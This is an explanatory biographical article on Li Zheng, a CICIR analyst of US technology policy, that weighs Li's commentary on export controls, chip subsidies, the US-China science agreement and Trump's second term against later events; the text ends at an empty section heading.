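# Li Zheng (李峥), scholar of US technology policy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations

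## Who is Li Zheng, and what is known of Li's career?

Li Zheng (李峥) is a Chinese scholar who writes about US science and technology policy and US-China relations. The only employer listed in Li's bylines is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR, 中国现代国际关系研究院), a state think tank in Beijing that provides China's leadership with research on foreign affairs. Li's known work consists of short signed commentaries on subjects including semiconductor subsidies, artificial intelligence and Donald Trump's foreign policy.

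There is little public information about Li's life. Much more is available about CICIR, and Li's opinions are hard to weigh without knowing what kind of institution it is.

### CICIR and the Chinese state

CICIR covers every region of the world but gives most of its attention to the United States. The Open Source Center, a US intelligence office that followed foreign media, counted the articles in CICIR's main Chinese journal, 现代国际关系 (*Contemporary International Relations*), for its *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). In the issues from June 2009 to the end of 2010, 53 percent of the articles on foreign subjects were about the United States. The share in CICIR's English-language journal was 60 percent.

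According to the same profile, CICIR's website then listed its tasks as compiling reports on political, economic, diplomatic, military and social questions, submitting results to "relevant government departments", carrying out government-commissioned projects, holding exchanges with foreign scholars, and teaching master's and doctoral students. In 2011 CICIR had 380 researchers and administrators, including 150 research fellows and associate research fellows. They worked in 11 institutes, eight centres and two smaller divisions. Some of these cover a region, as the Institute of American Studies does, and others a subject such as arms control or the world economy.

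CICIR is older than its website suggests. *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002), by the American political scientist David Shambaugh, traces its roots to the Communist Party's intelligence work during the war with Japan. It became an institute in 1965, the founding year that The Statesman's Yearbook's *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations* (2018) also gives. When the Cultural Revolution closed China's other international relations institutes, CICIR apparently kept a core group at work, and its staff helped the leadership prepare for the visits of Henry Kissinger and Richard Nixon. CICIR dates its founding to 1980, probably because the authorities made it an "open" unit that year, which allowed its staff to meet foreigners.

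CICIR's most discussed tie is to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. According to Shambaugh, the government put CICIR under the ministry's administrative and financial authority when it created the ministry in the early 1980s, and the leadership moved CICIR back under the Party's Central Committee in 1999. Writing after that move, Shambaugh still placed CICIR under both the ministry and the Central Committee's Foreign Affairs Office, and wrote that the ministry paid most of CICIR's bills.

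Nine years later the Open Source Center also described CICIR as affiliated with the ministry, and added that Chinese media rarely acknowledge this. Its best Chinese evidence was a January 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a journal of the official Xinhua News Agency, that called CICIR "subordinate" to the ministry. Its weaker evidence included claims from *Cheng Ming*, a Hong Kong monthly hostile to Beijing and prone to sensation, and *Chien Shao*, a similar Hong Kong magazine. *Cheng Ming* claimed that CICIR was the ministry's Eighth Bureau. *Chien Shao* accepted that CICIR did intelligence analysis for the ministry, but said it had instead been the eighth bureau of an older Party intelligence department and lost that status when the department merged into the new ministry in 1983.

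CICIR's exact relationship to the ministry is still unclear. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy writing, calls CICIR both "affiliated with" the ministry and "a bureau of" it on the same 2026 page, *Original Source: China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations*. The evidence better supports "affiliated with."

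Careers also link CICIR and the Ministry of State Security. Geng Huichang, who became Minister of State Security in 2007, had been CICIR's president from 1990 to 1993, according to Hong Kong press reports collected by the Open Source Center. Yuan Peng directed Li's own institute, the Institute of American Studies, before becoming CICIR's president, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Dr. Peng Yuan*. In 2023 Yuan reportedly became a vice minister of State Security, possibly under a changed name. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington research group, takes this as a sign of a "revolving door", but it relies on a media report that was itself partly speculation. None of this is evidence of an individual researcher's duties, and Li's bylines name only CICIR.

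### Posts and rank

The best-established fact about Li's career is that Li was an associate research fellow at CICIR's Institute of American Studies in July 2021. This comes from the Chinese byline (中国现代国际关系研究院美国所副研究员) on Li's commentary about the Biden administration's technology strategy, which Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the *Global Times*, published on 30 July. The volunteer translation site Watching America carried it in English, with the original text below, as *Biden Wants To Change Tracks in US-China Technology Competition* (2021), and translated Li's title as "associate researcher". In Chinese research institutes, that rank is one step below full research fellow and roughly matches associate professor at a university.

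Li therefore worked on technology, at least in 2021, as a specialist on the United States and not as a member of a technology department. CICIR now also has such a department, the Institute of Science, Technology and Cybersecurity.

The page *Li Zheng* on China-US Focus, an English-language commentary site on relations between the two countries, gives Li a second title, "Assistant Research Processor", where "Processor" is almost certainly a slip for "Professor". The Institute of Chinese Studies in Delhi, in an undated notice of a *Delegation Visit* from CICIR, listed two of Li's colleagues as "Assistant Research Professor", one of them from the Institute of American Studies, so CICIR staff have used the corrected title in English.

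Even with its spelling corrected, the label does not match the Huanqiu byline. "Assistant" normally translates 助理研究员, the rank below associate research fellow (副研究员). Li may have held the lower rank when *Tech Prospects 10 Years Out* (2020) appeared on the site in January 2020 and been promoted by July 2021. The label may also be a loose translation of 副研究员.

The label alone cannot establish Li's current rank. It appears with the same misspelling above *Keeping One's Head in the Tech Arena* (October 2020) and *What Tech Policy Might Look Like Under Trump 2.0* (January 2025), and on the author page, where the newest article is dated 6 March 2026. The unchanged misspelling suggests that nobody has revised the label. The site may also print one stored description above all of an author's articles, regardless of date, in which case the label is not good evidence of Li's rank even in 2020.

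The latest position with a dated source is from July 2021, when Li was an associate research fellow at the Institute of American Studies. For the years since, the only source is the CICIR affiliation that China-US Focus prints with Li's articles, most recently in March 2026. This is reasonable evidence that Li was still at CICIR, but it is weaker than a fresh byline because it comes from the same unrevised line, which would not show a promotion or a move to another institute after 2021.

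### Publications and public roles

Thirteen commentaries carry Li's name together with CICIR's. Huanqiu published the one from July 2021, and the other twelve appeared on China-US Focus.

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2020 | China-US relations in science and technology over the coming decade |
| 8 October 2020 | US measures against Chinese technology companies |
| 30 July 2021 | The Biden administration's technology strategy |
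| 28 April 2023 | Social effects and security threats of AI |
| 3 October 2023 | The China-US Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement |
| 3 November 2023 | Relations after Foreign Minister Wang Yi's visit to the United States |
| 9 January 2024 | Risks and benefits of AI, and competition over it |
| 19 July 2024 | The balance between competition and cooperation |
| 6 September 2024 | Displacement of people by climate change |
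| 13 January 2025 | Technology policy under the incoming Trump administration |
| 4 July 2025 | The break between Trump and Elon Musk |
| 5 November 2025 | Trump's neglect of science as a source of American power |
| 6 March 2026 | Trump, uncertainty and the balance of power |

Eight of the thirteen essays deal with science, technology or AI. Every essay since the start of 2025 has been about Trump, and the latest is on grand strategy. Technology is no longer the main subject. The list is probably incomplete because the China-US Focus author page starts in April 2023. It omits both essays from 2020 and may omit others from the years between.

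Neither that page nor the Huanqiu byline gives Li's education, date of birth or year of joining CICIR. Neither mentions any books, articles in Chinese academic journals or participation in Track 2 dialogues, which are policy talks between non-officials of different countries, such as scholars and retired diplomats. The lack of information about journal articles is the larger gap, because a full article in 现代国际关系 would show much more about how Li works than a commentary of a page or two, which has little room for sources or method.

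The lack of a public record of Li in Track 2 talks is weak evidence that Li took no part. The Open Source Center recorded that CICIR's staff often meet foreign visitors behind closed doors, and such meetings may leave no public list of names. CICIR was also not the main Chinese host for Track 2 talks when Shambaugh surveyed the field, because the Foreign Ministry had given that role to its own think tank, the China Institute of International Studies.

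### How far Li's commentary reflects official thinking

Foreign readers usually want to know whether a CICIR scholar is expressing a personal view or the government's. There is a serious case for treating such writing as a signal of government thinking. Shambaugh argued that the journals of Chinese think tanks offer "early warning indicators" of coming policies. For example, China's 2000 defence White Paper surprised many foreign analysts with its harsh criticism of the United States, but civilian and military think tanks had previewed the specifics in their journals over the previous year. Shambaugh also observed that think-tank staff sometimes carry messages to foreign officials and audiences, including some that cannot go through official channels.

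Li's position at CICIR strengthens the case for reading his work. The Berlin-based Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), in *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), found that "official" think tanks, those inside party and state organisations, have the most direct effect on policy. CICIR fits that description if it is subordinate to a ministry. CSIS, in its note on *Contemporary International Relations*, credits CICIR with significant influence on how state and Party leaders think about foreign policy. Intelligence analysts have a more practical reason to read such material. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, notes that open sources rarely reveal secrets such as war plans, but usually provide the foundation for assessing what Chinese leaders intend.

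Closeness to power also brings control. MERICS describes the official think tanks as the most controlled research environments. Shambaugh found that during the 1980s analysis often had to support policy, and that scholars more than once had to justify steps the government had already taken for practical reasons. By 2002 the work had become more empirical, but most of it still used stock concepts such as multipolarity and the critique of American "hegemony". When an essay by Li agrees with the government's line, Li's institute may have helped shape that line, or Li may simply know what it is.

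CICIR also advises officials through internal and classified channels, not through public essays. In Shambaugh's time, much of its writing consisted of briefings before state visits, which covered the foreign leaders' biographies, the political situation in their countries, and their past statements on China and Taiwan. Any briefings of this kind that Li has written are not public.

CICIR's influence is disputed. Shambaugh judged that it had been declining since the mid-1990s, because senior analysts had retired or died without adequate replacements and because the Foreign Ministry had come to dominate policy. That finding is more than twenty years old and may no longer hold. Rankings that suggest greater influence are not much stronger evidence. A forum of Chinese think tanks placed CICIR sixth in the country in 2006, but the Open Source Center reported that the ranking was based partly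 on how many reports each think tank had submitted to the government, which is a better measure of effort than of influence.

The best evidence for reading think-tank writing as a signal is the White Paper example, in which several civilian and military journals made similar criticisms over a year. A single commentary by one associate research fellow is good evidence of how an America specialist inside a state institution explains US policy, and of what such a person can publish. It is weak evidence of what the leadership intends unless the same argument also appears in official documents or other institutes' journals. Li wrote the Huanqiu article in Chinese for readers at home and the China-US Focus essays for foreigners, so a difference in tone between them need not mean that Li's views changed.

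### Namesakes

Li Zheng is a common name, and careless searching will credit CICIR's Li with other people's work. The closest match is an energy-policy scholar at Sun Yat-sen University whose name is written with the same characters. This Li Zheng took a doctorate at Xiamen University and joined Sun Yat-sen in July 2022, according to the university's staff page, *李峥 助理教授* (2022). The scholar's papers on renewable energy and carbon emissions are easy to misattribute because CICIR's Li has also written about climate change.

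Watching America used the reversed form "Zheng Li" for the Huanqiu article. A different person, a physicist profiled in Peking University's *李铮*, also publishes in English under that name. The two given names are different characters, 峥 and 铮, both spelled "Zheng".

Within CICIR, Li Zheng is most likely to be confused with Li Yan (李艳), who heads the Institute of Science, Technology and Cybersecurity. Li Yan wrote *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* (2026), a commentary against zero-sum thinking about AI, for the business news outlet Yicai. Li Zheng has also covered this subject, so a citation to "Li, CICIR" could refer to either of them.

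A quotation in a University of Hong Kong glossary may be Li's. The entry *techno-nationalism 科技民族主義* quotes a 李崢, Li's name in traditional characters, from a *China Times* report of 3 October 2020. The topic fits Li's work, and the report appeared five days before *Keeping One's Head in the Tech Arena*. But the entry does not mention CICIR, so the quotation cannot safely be attributed to Li.

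## How did Li explain US technology policy before 2025?

From 2018 to 2024, Li held that Washington saw China's rise in technology as a threat and wanted to slow it. Li's account of Washington's approach changed more. Li first described a comprehensive containment effort, then a shift under Joe Biden towards speeding up American innovation, and by 2024 a rivalry that would outlast any one president.

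### Technology as the "last barrier"

Li's earliest known statement on US technology policy appears in Adam Segal's *Seizing Core Technologies* (2019), an article in *China Leadership Monitor*. Segal directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He quoted Li as writing that the United States views technology as the "last barrier" against China's challenge. Li wrote that US actions had "risen to the strategic level" and sought to curb China's technology industry "systematically and comprehensively".

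Segal quoted Li in English without a note. The next note, on a remark by the former Chinese diplomat Zhou Xiaoming, cites an article of 6 August 2018 on the Chinese finance site Gucheng, 美国对中国企业技术封锁 想遏制中国高科技发展和创新 ("US technology blockade against Chinese firms seeks to contain China's high-tech development and innovation"). Li's words probably come from the same article. If so, they predate Li's first known signed commentary by 17 months.

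Segal cited Li as evidence that Chinese officials and academics shared a conviction that Washington wanted to contain China. He argued that this conviction helped explain why Beijing was spending heavily on "core technologies" such as semiconductors.

US officials had more specific reasons for some of the measures. In April 2018 they barred American firms from supplying the telecoms company ZTE for seven years because it had broken a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran. Prosecutors accused the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of stealing memory technology from the American company Micron, and Huawei of stealing trade secrets from T-Mobile. Officials also feared military-civil fusion, China's programme for putting civilian technology to military use.

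Other measures fit Li's description better. The Trump administration put a 25 percent tariff on 1,300 products linked to Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to upgrade its manufacturing, and Congress tightened investment screening and export controls. "Systematically" is a fair word for policies that covered so much. But their breadth does not show the motive, since a government worried about theft and military use might also act on many fronts.

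### Why Li doubted decoupling in 2020

In *Tech Prospects 10 Years Out* (January 2020), Li discussed the fear that China and the United States would decouple, or cut their ties in technology, data, capital and talent, within ten years. Li began with a failed forecast from 2010, when the two governments created the China-US Innovation Dialogue and expected to build an equal and open technology market even before they negotiated on free trade. In Li's view, they had overrated the influence of business. Companies wanted to cooperate, but the security concerns of the US military and intelligence agencies prevailed.

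Zhao Gang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, gave Trump a larger role in his explanation than Li did. In *寻找竞合状态下的最大公约数* (2018), Zhao wrote that Trump's arrival had stalled the dialogue and the two countries' joint committee on scientific cooperation. Li's explanation fits later events better, because many of the restrictions outlasted Trump's first term.

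Li thought that predictions of full decoupling made the opposite mistake of overrating security. Li expected three trends to shape the decade. First, computing would keep getting cheaper, which would spread demand to poorer countries and make companies care more about cost than about politics. Second, public worry about technology would grow because existing law could not deal with machines that replace human decisions, and more governments would restrict some uses of technology. Third, competition would leave room for only a few platforms and standards.

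For the first trend, Li forecast that a unit of computing might cost less than 7 percent of its 2020 price by 2030. Li cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Halving the cost every two years would bring the price down to about 3 percent after a decade, and halving it every 2.5 years would bring it down to 6.25 percent, so Li's ceiling allows for a slower pace than the classic version of the law. Reaching 7 percent by 2030 requires a fall of about 23 percent a year, which would put the price at roughly 16 percent of its 2020 level by the end of 2026. Li did not specify whether the unit was a transistor, a calculation or an hour of rented server time. These costs can change at different rates, so no single measure can test the forecast.

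The case against decoupling rested more on the third trend. Every technology company would like its own closed system, Li wrote, but customers reject systems that are less efficient or convenient. Microsoft launched a phone operating system in 2010 to compete with Apple and Google, but the attempt had failed by 2014. A country that chose to decouple would run the same risk, because its new system would have to beat established rivals whose development costs were lower.

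The analogy is imperfect because Microsoft's customers could buy another phone, whereas a government that blocks a foreign supplier removes that choice and so creates a market for the substitute. Segal had already reported that Huawei built its own operating systems for phones and laptops in case sanctions cut it off from Google and Microsoft. Li's argument is stronger on the cost of decoupling than on its likelihood, and Li did not rule it out. Li raised the possibility that decoupling would happen only on a small scale, which came close to the policy Biden's officials later described.

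### The July 2021 article on Biden's strategy

Li's fullest account of US policy is the Huanqiu article of July 2021. It opens with Biden's complaint that the United States had fallen from first to eighth in the world in research spending as a share of GDP, while China had climbed from ninth to second. Li argued that Biden had kept Trump's restrictions on Chinese technology companies but did not expect to win the contest through them. In Li's account, Biden doubted that decoupling would bring factories and talent home or slow China down. His new plan was to widen the American lead by speeding up innovation at home. Li thought this plan deserved extra vigilance because its effects would be slow and easy to overlook.

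Li called human rights and the military use of civilian technology pretexts for suppressing Chinese firms, but offered no evidence that US officials were insincere. Kei Koizumi, a senior science official in Biden's White House, argued in an interview with The Wire China that the chips that run commercial AI also have military and security uses, and that a Chinese military with the world's best AI could defeat US forces "without firing a shot". In Beijing in August 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo denied that Washington sought to decouple but refused to loosen controls on technology with possible military uses (McDonald 2023, *Gina Raimondo’s double message to China*). Officials can sincerely hold these security concerns and also want to stay ahead of China, so the concerns do not refute Li's claim that the controls serve competition.

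#### The two American reports

Li traced the new approach to two reports. *Meeting the China Challenge* (November 2020) recommended "selective decoupling" and a "small yard, high fence", meaning strictly protecting a short list of critical technologies while keeping other exchange open. It also called for much more spending on basic research, and attributed the erosion of US strength more to American policy mistakes than to China's actions.

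Li's Chinese text wrongly attributes this report to a technology group under a "China Task Force" of the US Congress. The English translation correctly names the Working Group on Science and Technology in U.S.-China Relations, a private group chaired by Peter Cowhey of the University of California San Diego. Li may have confused House Republicans' 2020 China Task Force with the Task Force on U.S.-China Policy, run by Cowhey's university and the Asia Society, a New York non-profit. The attribution also contradicts Li's own paragraph, which introduces both reports as coming from outside government (来自民间). The error could lead a Chinese reader to think that Congress had backed the proposals.

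The other report, *Asymmetric Competition*, became public in January 2021. Li credited it to a think tank called the China Strategy Group, but the group was an ad hoc panel led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jared Cohen, who ran a Google research unit. The panel divided the technology contest into choke points, zero-sum competition, security risks and "accelerators" (加速器, translated as "gas pedals"). Li used "accelerators" for technologies such as advanced chips, which drive progress in defence, communications and AI at the same time.

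Li claimed that the reports had a "profound impact" on Biden's policy. The article shows only that the policy resembled the recommendations, and officials and outside experts could have reached the same view separately. Li was still early in telling Chinese readers about the "small yard". By September 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was publicly defending restrictions under that name, according to *美打造“小院高墙”是注定徒劳的政治短视行为* (2023), a Huanqiu commentary by Xi Weijian of the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen. Xi listed three tests for restricting a technology: it matters to national security, the United States leads in it, and Chinese universities and companies know relatively little about it.

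In *塑造大国竞争的工具* (2021), Yin Nannan and Liu Guozhu of Zhejiang University agreed with Li that Biden had moved to selective decoupling, but saw alliances as his main new tool. He wanted allies to coordinate their investment screening, technology transfer reviews and technical standards. Li's 2021 article leaves out allies, a serious omission that Li corrected in 2024.

Liu Jin, a doctoral student at Nankai University, stressed continuity in *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* (2024). Liu argued that Biden kept Trump's aim of decoupling and pursued it in graduated steps, which made the policy more deceptive and more dangerous. CICIR published the article in its own journal, so it did not require contributors to share Li's interpretation.

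#### The money

Li identified three policy changes: a large increase in research funding, subsidies for chipmaking, and an early move to shape the rules on technology and digital trade. Li gave figures for the first two, which can be compared with what Congress did.

| Item | Li's figure, July 2021 | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Research at several agencies over five years | $190 billion | Authorised roughly $170 billion in August 2022 |
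| National Science Foundation, next fiscal year | $10.2 billion requested, up 20 percent | Provided about $8.8 billion, up 4 percent |
| Semiconductor industry | More than $50 billion | Appropriated $52.7 billion and added a 25 percent tax credit |

Li was right about chips. Congress funded subsidies through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and by January 2025 the Commerce Department had finalised more than $30 billion in awards to manufacturers. Companies receive the money in stages as they build, so spending lags behind awards. Koizumi, who helped design the law, told The Wire China that officials carried out the chip programme quickly, though the second Trump administration later changed or cancelled parts of it. He said the subsidies were for national security, because the country needed to keep some ability to make advanced chips at home.

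Li wrote that research budgets would stop tracking inflation and leap "exponentially", but the National Science Foundation's increase for fiscal 2022 was smaller than that year's inflation. The forecast failed because Li assumed that the government would spend the money Congress had authorised. An authorisation sets a ceiling, and Congress must still appropriate the funds each year. For 2024, Congress had authorised about $15.6 billion for the foundation but provided about $9.1 billion.

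Li wrote that Washington was already carrying out a digital trade proposal from *Asymmetric Competition* to separate the two countries' digital economies. Li gives no example in the article, so this is the least supported of the three changes.

#### Three challenges for China

Li warned that higher US research spending would draw talent and projects from around the world, including China. Most of the increase did not happen, and by 2024 Li was instead complaining that visa limits and security checks were obstructing Chinese students in the United States.

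A second danger was that the world's technology would split into two systems with few shared ideas, markets or customers. In January 2020 Li had called decoupling perhaps "overly pessimistic", but eighteen months later wrote that the risk of a split was rising. The change may reflect events or Li's switch to a Chinese audience.

Li also expected the United States to "change lanes" (换道), meaning that it would stop racing China in 5G and everyday uses of AI and try to dominate less mature fields, such as strong AI, quantum computing and genetic engineering, where China would find it hard to catch up. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's technology tracker, which The Wire China cited in its interview with Koizumi, later put China ahead in 66 of 74 critical technologies and the United States in eight. Koizumi thought that China's basic research in AI was catching up with American work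 and might be surpassing it. Both judgments are evidence against the idea that China would struggle to follow the United States into new fields of research, though neither measures the quality of finished products.

### The science agreement

Li's essays of 2023 and 2024 turned to how China and the United States could still cooperate, and above all to the China-US Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it on 31 January 1979, weeks after their governments established diplomatic relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2023), it was the first major agreement between the two countries. The two governments extended it in 2018 with amendments that addressed American complaints about intellectual property theft and forced technology transfer.

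In June 2023, Republican lawmakers led by Mike Gallagher asked the State Department to let the US-China science agreement expire in August. They argued that Beijing had used it to advance its military aims and would do so again, according to *Gallagher* (2023), a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Alexander Gray, a former Trump official, wanted Washington to sign science agreements with allies instead, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in September.

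Li defended the agreement in October 2023, arguing that scientific ties had always been the quickest to recover after friction between the two countries. Li also said that both governments would need to work at it for years if the agreement was to outlast American election cycles. The history of recovery is a reason to keep the agreement, but it does not answer Gallagher's objection, which was about what China's military gained from cooperation.

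In July 2024, Li made a broader argument in *The Future of China-U.S. Sci-Tech Cooperation* (Li, 2024), giving three reasons why relations had worsened. Americans had come to see China as their main competitor in frontier technologies. Washington was taking control of supply chains that had once tied the two economies together. And China had advanced far enough to pursue the same goals as the United States, so the two countries now competed where they had once complemented each other. The remarks that Segal quoted do not include this last reason, which attributes part of the conflict to China's success and would apply even without ill will in Washington.

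In Li's view, Republicans tended to push competition to its limit, as Trump did in attacking Chinese 5G companies, while Democrats cared more about American competitiveness, and Biden had worked through alliances to build supply chains against China. Li expected cooperation to get harder whichever party won in November 2024. He also reported tighter US export controls and investment restrictions, which shows that the 2021 emphasis on faster innovation was only part of Biden's policy.

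Li proposed that China and the United States protect student exchange and basic research, and work together on clean energy, vaccines and poverty. The most ambitious proposal was to define the limits of national security in technology. Li wrote that neither country should seek absolute security, and that each should recognise the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions look like threats to the other. Regular talks on sensitive technologies would reduce misjudgment. Such talks would help if the two governments were misreading each other, but would do less about the American fear that China's military will use whatever technology it can obtain, because that fear concerns capability and would remain even after frank talks.

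Two six-month extensions, from August 2023 and February 2024, kept the agreement in force, according to *清楚彼此关切,合作取得重要突破!中美科技合作协定续签5年* (2024) by the *Global Times* reporters 王逸 and 郝爽言. Li's July article said the next deadline was three months away, but it was less than six weeks away. The deadline passed on 27 August without a renewal. Lan (2024) reported in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* that on 13 December the two governments signed a protocol extending the agreement for five years, backdated to August.

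The new version is much narrower. McKenzie (2024) explained in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* that it covers only basic research and excludes work on critical and emerging technologies. It also adds rules on data sharing and researchers' safety. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* (2025) notes that the new agreement also leaves out the social sciences and humanities and applies only to work between the two governments. Beijing had always read the old agreement as support for scientific cooperation in general.

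The renewed agreement matches part of what Li wanted. Semafor's *Landmark US-China science pact renewed in rare bright spot for relations* (2024) cited Li's call for more cooperation in non-sensitive areas such as climate and vaccines, and basic research in those fields can continue. The agreement does not cover the sensitive technologies on which Li had hoped for regular talks. It runs to August 2029, past the next presidential election. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, attacked the renewal as an attempt to constrain the incoming administration.

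Some exchange has continued since. In May 2026, China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described cooperation as "selective and layered", focused on non-sensitive research and academic exchange. Its examples included a March visit by high school students from Muscatine, Iowa, who discussed AI with students in Shijiazhuang.

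## What has Li argued about the second Trump administration?

Li grew more critical of Trump during his second term. In January 2025, a week before the inauguration, Li thought Trump's habit of putting immediate interests first might ease the pressure on some Chinese companies. By March 2026, Li saw Trump's deal-making as one reason his foreign policy would not last.

### Export controls and chips

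In the January 2025 essay, Li expected technology relations between the United States and China to get worse. Li predicted that Trump's promised trade war would bring wider export controls and pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to sell China less chipmaking equipment. In Li's view, Trump had little interest in constructive talks, and a hawkish Congress might pass measures that had stalled under Biden. Li also expected a campaign like the Clean Network, which in Trump's first term sought to keep Chinese technology out of 5G networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables.

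Li hoped for relief partly because Trump had begun to praise TikTok. Li also thought the technologists around Trump, such as Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen, would make policy more rational because they knew the industry.

Controls did expand at first. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added more than 80 companies, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, according to Lia Zhu (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. In April the department required Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to get a special licence to sell its H20 chip in China. That effectively halted sales, according to Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with Biden's limits, so Trump's were for a time stricter.

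On 29 September 2025 the department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China responded ten days later with its own export controls, including controls on rare earth items overseas, as the trade scholar Cui Fan explained in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Washington later suspended the ownership rule.

The administration also eased controls. Trump lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, and in August his administration proposed taking 15 percent of the revenue in exchange for licences. On 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has roughly six times the performance of the H20, according to Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026). The US government would take 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce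 office that runs export controls, put this into a rule on 13 January 2026. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The rule and a related chip tariff took effect two days later, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

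Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Trump said so again on CNBC on 23 November 2026, according to a Chinese translation of the interview on the news site ifeng (2026).

Li was therefore right that Trump would loosen some controls, but did not foresee which ones. Li's example was a video app, whereas Trump relaxed the controls that Biden's officials had guarded most closely. *Walling Off China*, a 2025 article in The Wire China, quoted Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan as saying that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation", and observed that those controls had become leverage in trade talks.

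There is some support for Li's view that any easing would come from technology insiders moderating policy. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that Biden's controls had failed to slow China and that it was better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued the same and lobbied for the H200 decision. Kei Koizumi, the former Biden official, told The Wire China that this view was legitimate and might be correct. But he complained that the administration had not gathered the evidence to show it, and that one company's access to the White House had replaced the usual review.

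#### Beijing's part in the outcome

In January 2025 Li wrote as if Washington alone would decide how much American technology reached China, but by 2026 Beijing was also limiting it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but records released by a House committee mark them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

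Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but announced on 17 November, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), gives a likely reason: about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

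#### The November 2026 rule

Washington tightened its controls again on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad that run on American chips, and BIS (2026) said a new rule would stop them from getting around existing restrictions this way. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

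The same rule formally cancelled most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a long-term expansion of controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That assessment supports Li's main forecast and covers a longer period than any single decision.

Trump's comments that day support Li's view of him as a pragmatist. The Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

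Li was less accurate about Congress and diplomacy. Li feared that Trump's team would work with the hawks, but by November 2026 senators were trying to restrain the administration with bills that would let Congress review chip licences. Other proposals would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. Li had expected that pressure to come from Trump himself. Li had also thought Trump uninterested in engagement, but he was about to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

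#### Chinese technology in other markets

The evidence for a new Clean Network is weaker. According to a Reuters report cited by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (May 2026), the State Department told its missions to spread the claim that Chinese companies steal American AI through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Brookings' *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* describes an effort to lock other countries into American AI technology.

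Both policies could cost Chinese companies customers, but neither amounts to asking allies to remove Chinese equipment. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* treats shutting Huawei out of AI infrastructure abroad as an option for Washington, not as existing policy.

### The break with Musk

Li had placed some hope in Trump's technologists, but six months later the most famous of them, Elon Musk, had fallen out publicly with Trump over the Republicans' spending bill. In *Elon Musk's Break with MAGA* (July 2025), Li argued that the quarrel exposed a deeper conflict between Trump's populist base and "accelerationists", wealthy technologists who want disruptive innovation and free markets.

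Much of that conflict concerns technology policy. In Li's account, accelerationists want to deregulate new industries, while the base favours technological protectionism and antitrust action against large companies. The base also opposes skilled immigration, even where American technology needs it. Li attributed this opposition to a concern for "racial purity", but the essay gives no evidence for this sweeping charge.

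Li's other example of the divide was online content. Musk had loosened moderation on his platform X, while Trump championed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to crack down on deepfake pornography. The law is weak evidence of that divide because nearly all Democrats in Congress also voted for it.

Li predicted that Trump would rely more on his base and that Trump's relationship with Musk was unlikely to recover fully. The two have at least made peace. Musk sat at the main table when Trump gave a state banquet for Xi on 24 September 2026, and next to Trump at a White House lunch for technology executives five days later, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster 央视新闻.

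A seating plan is only weak evidence that technology companies kept their influence after Musk left. The H200 decision is stronger evidence, because it gave Nvidia what it had lobbied for. Koizumi also described Trump's AI Action Plan as lifting restraints on American AI companies, which is close to the goals of the accelerationists Li described. These decisions cast doubt on Li's view that Musk's quarrel with Trump was a split between Trump and the accelerationists as a group. But Li also predicted that the group would return in the 2026 and 2028 elections, probably supporting very different politicians.

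### Trump and American science

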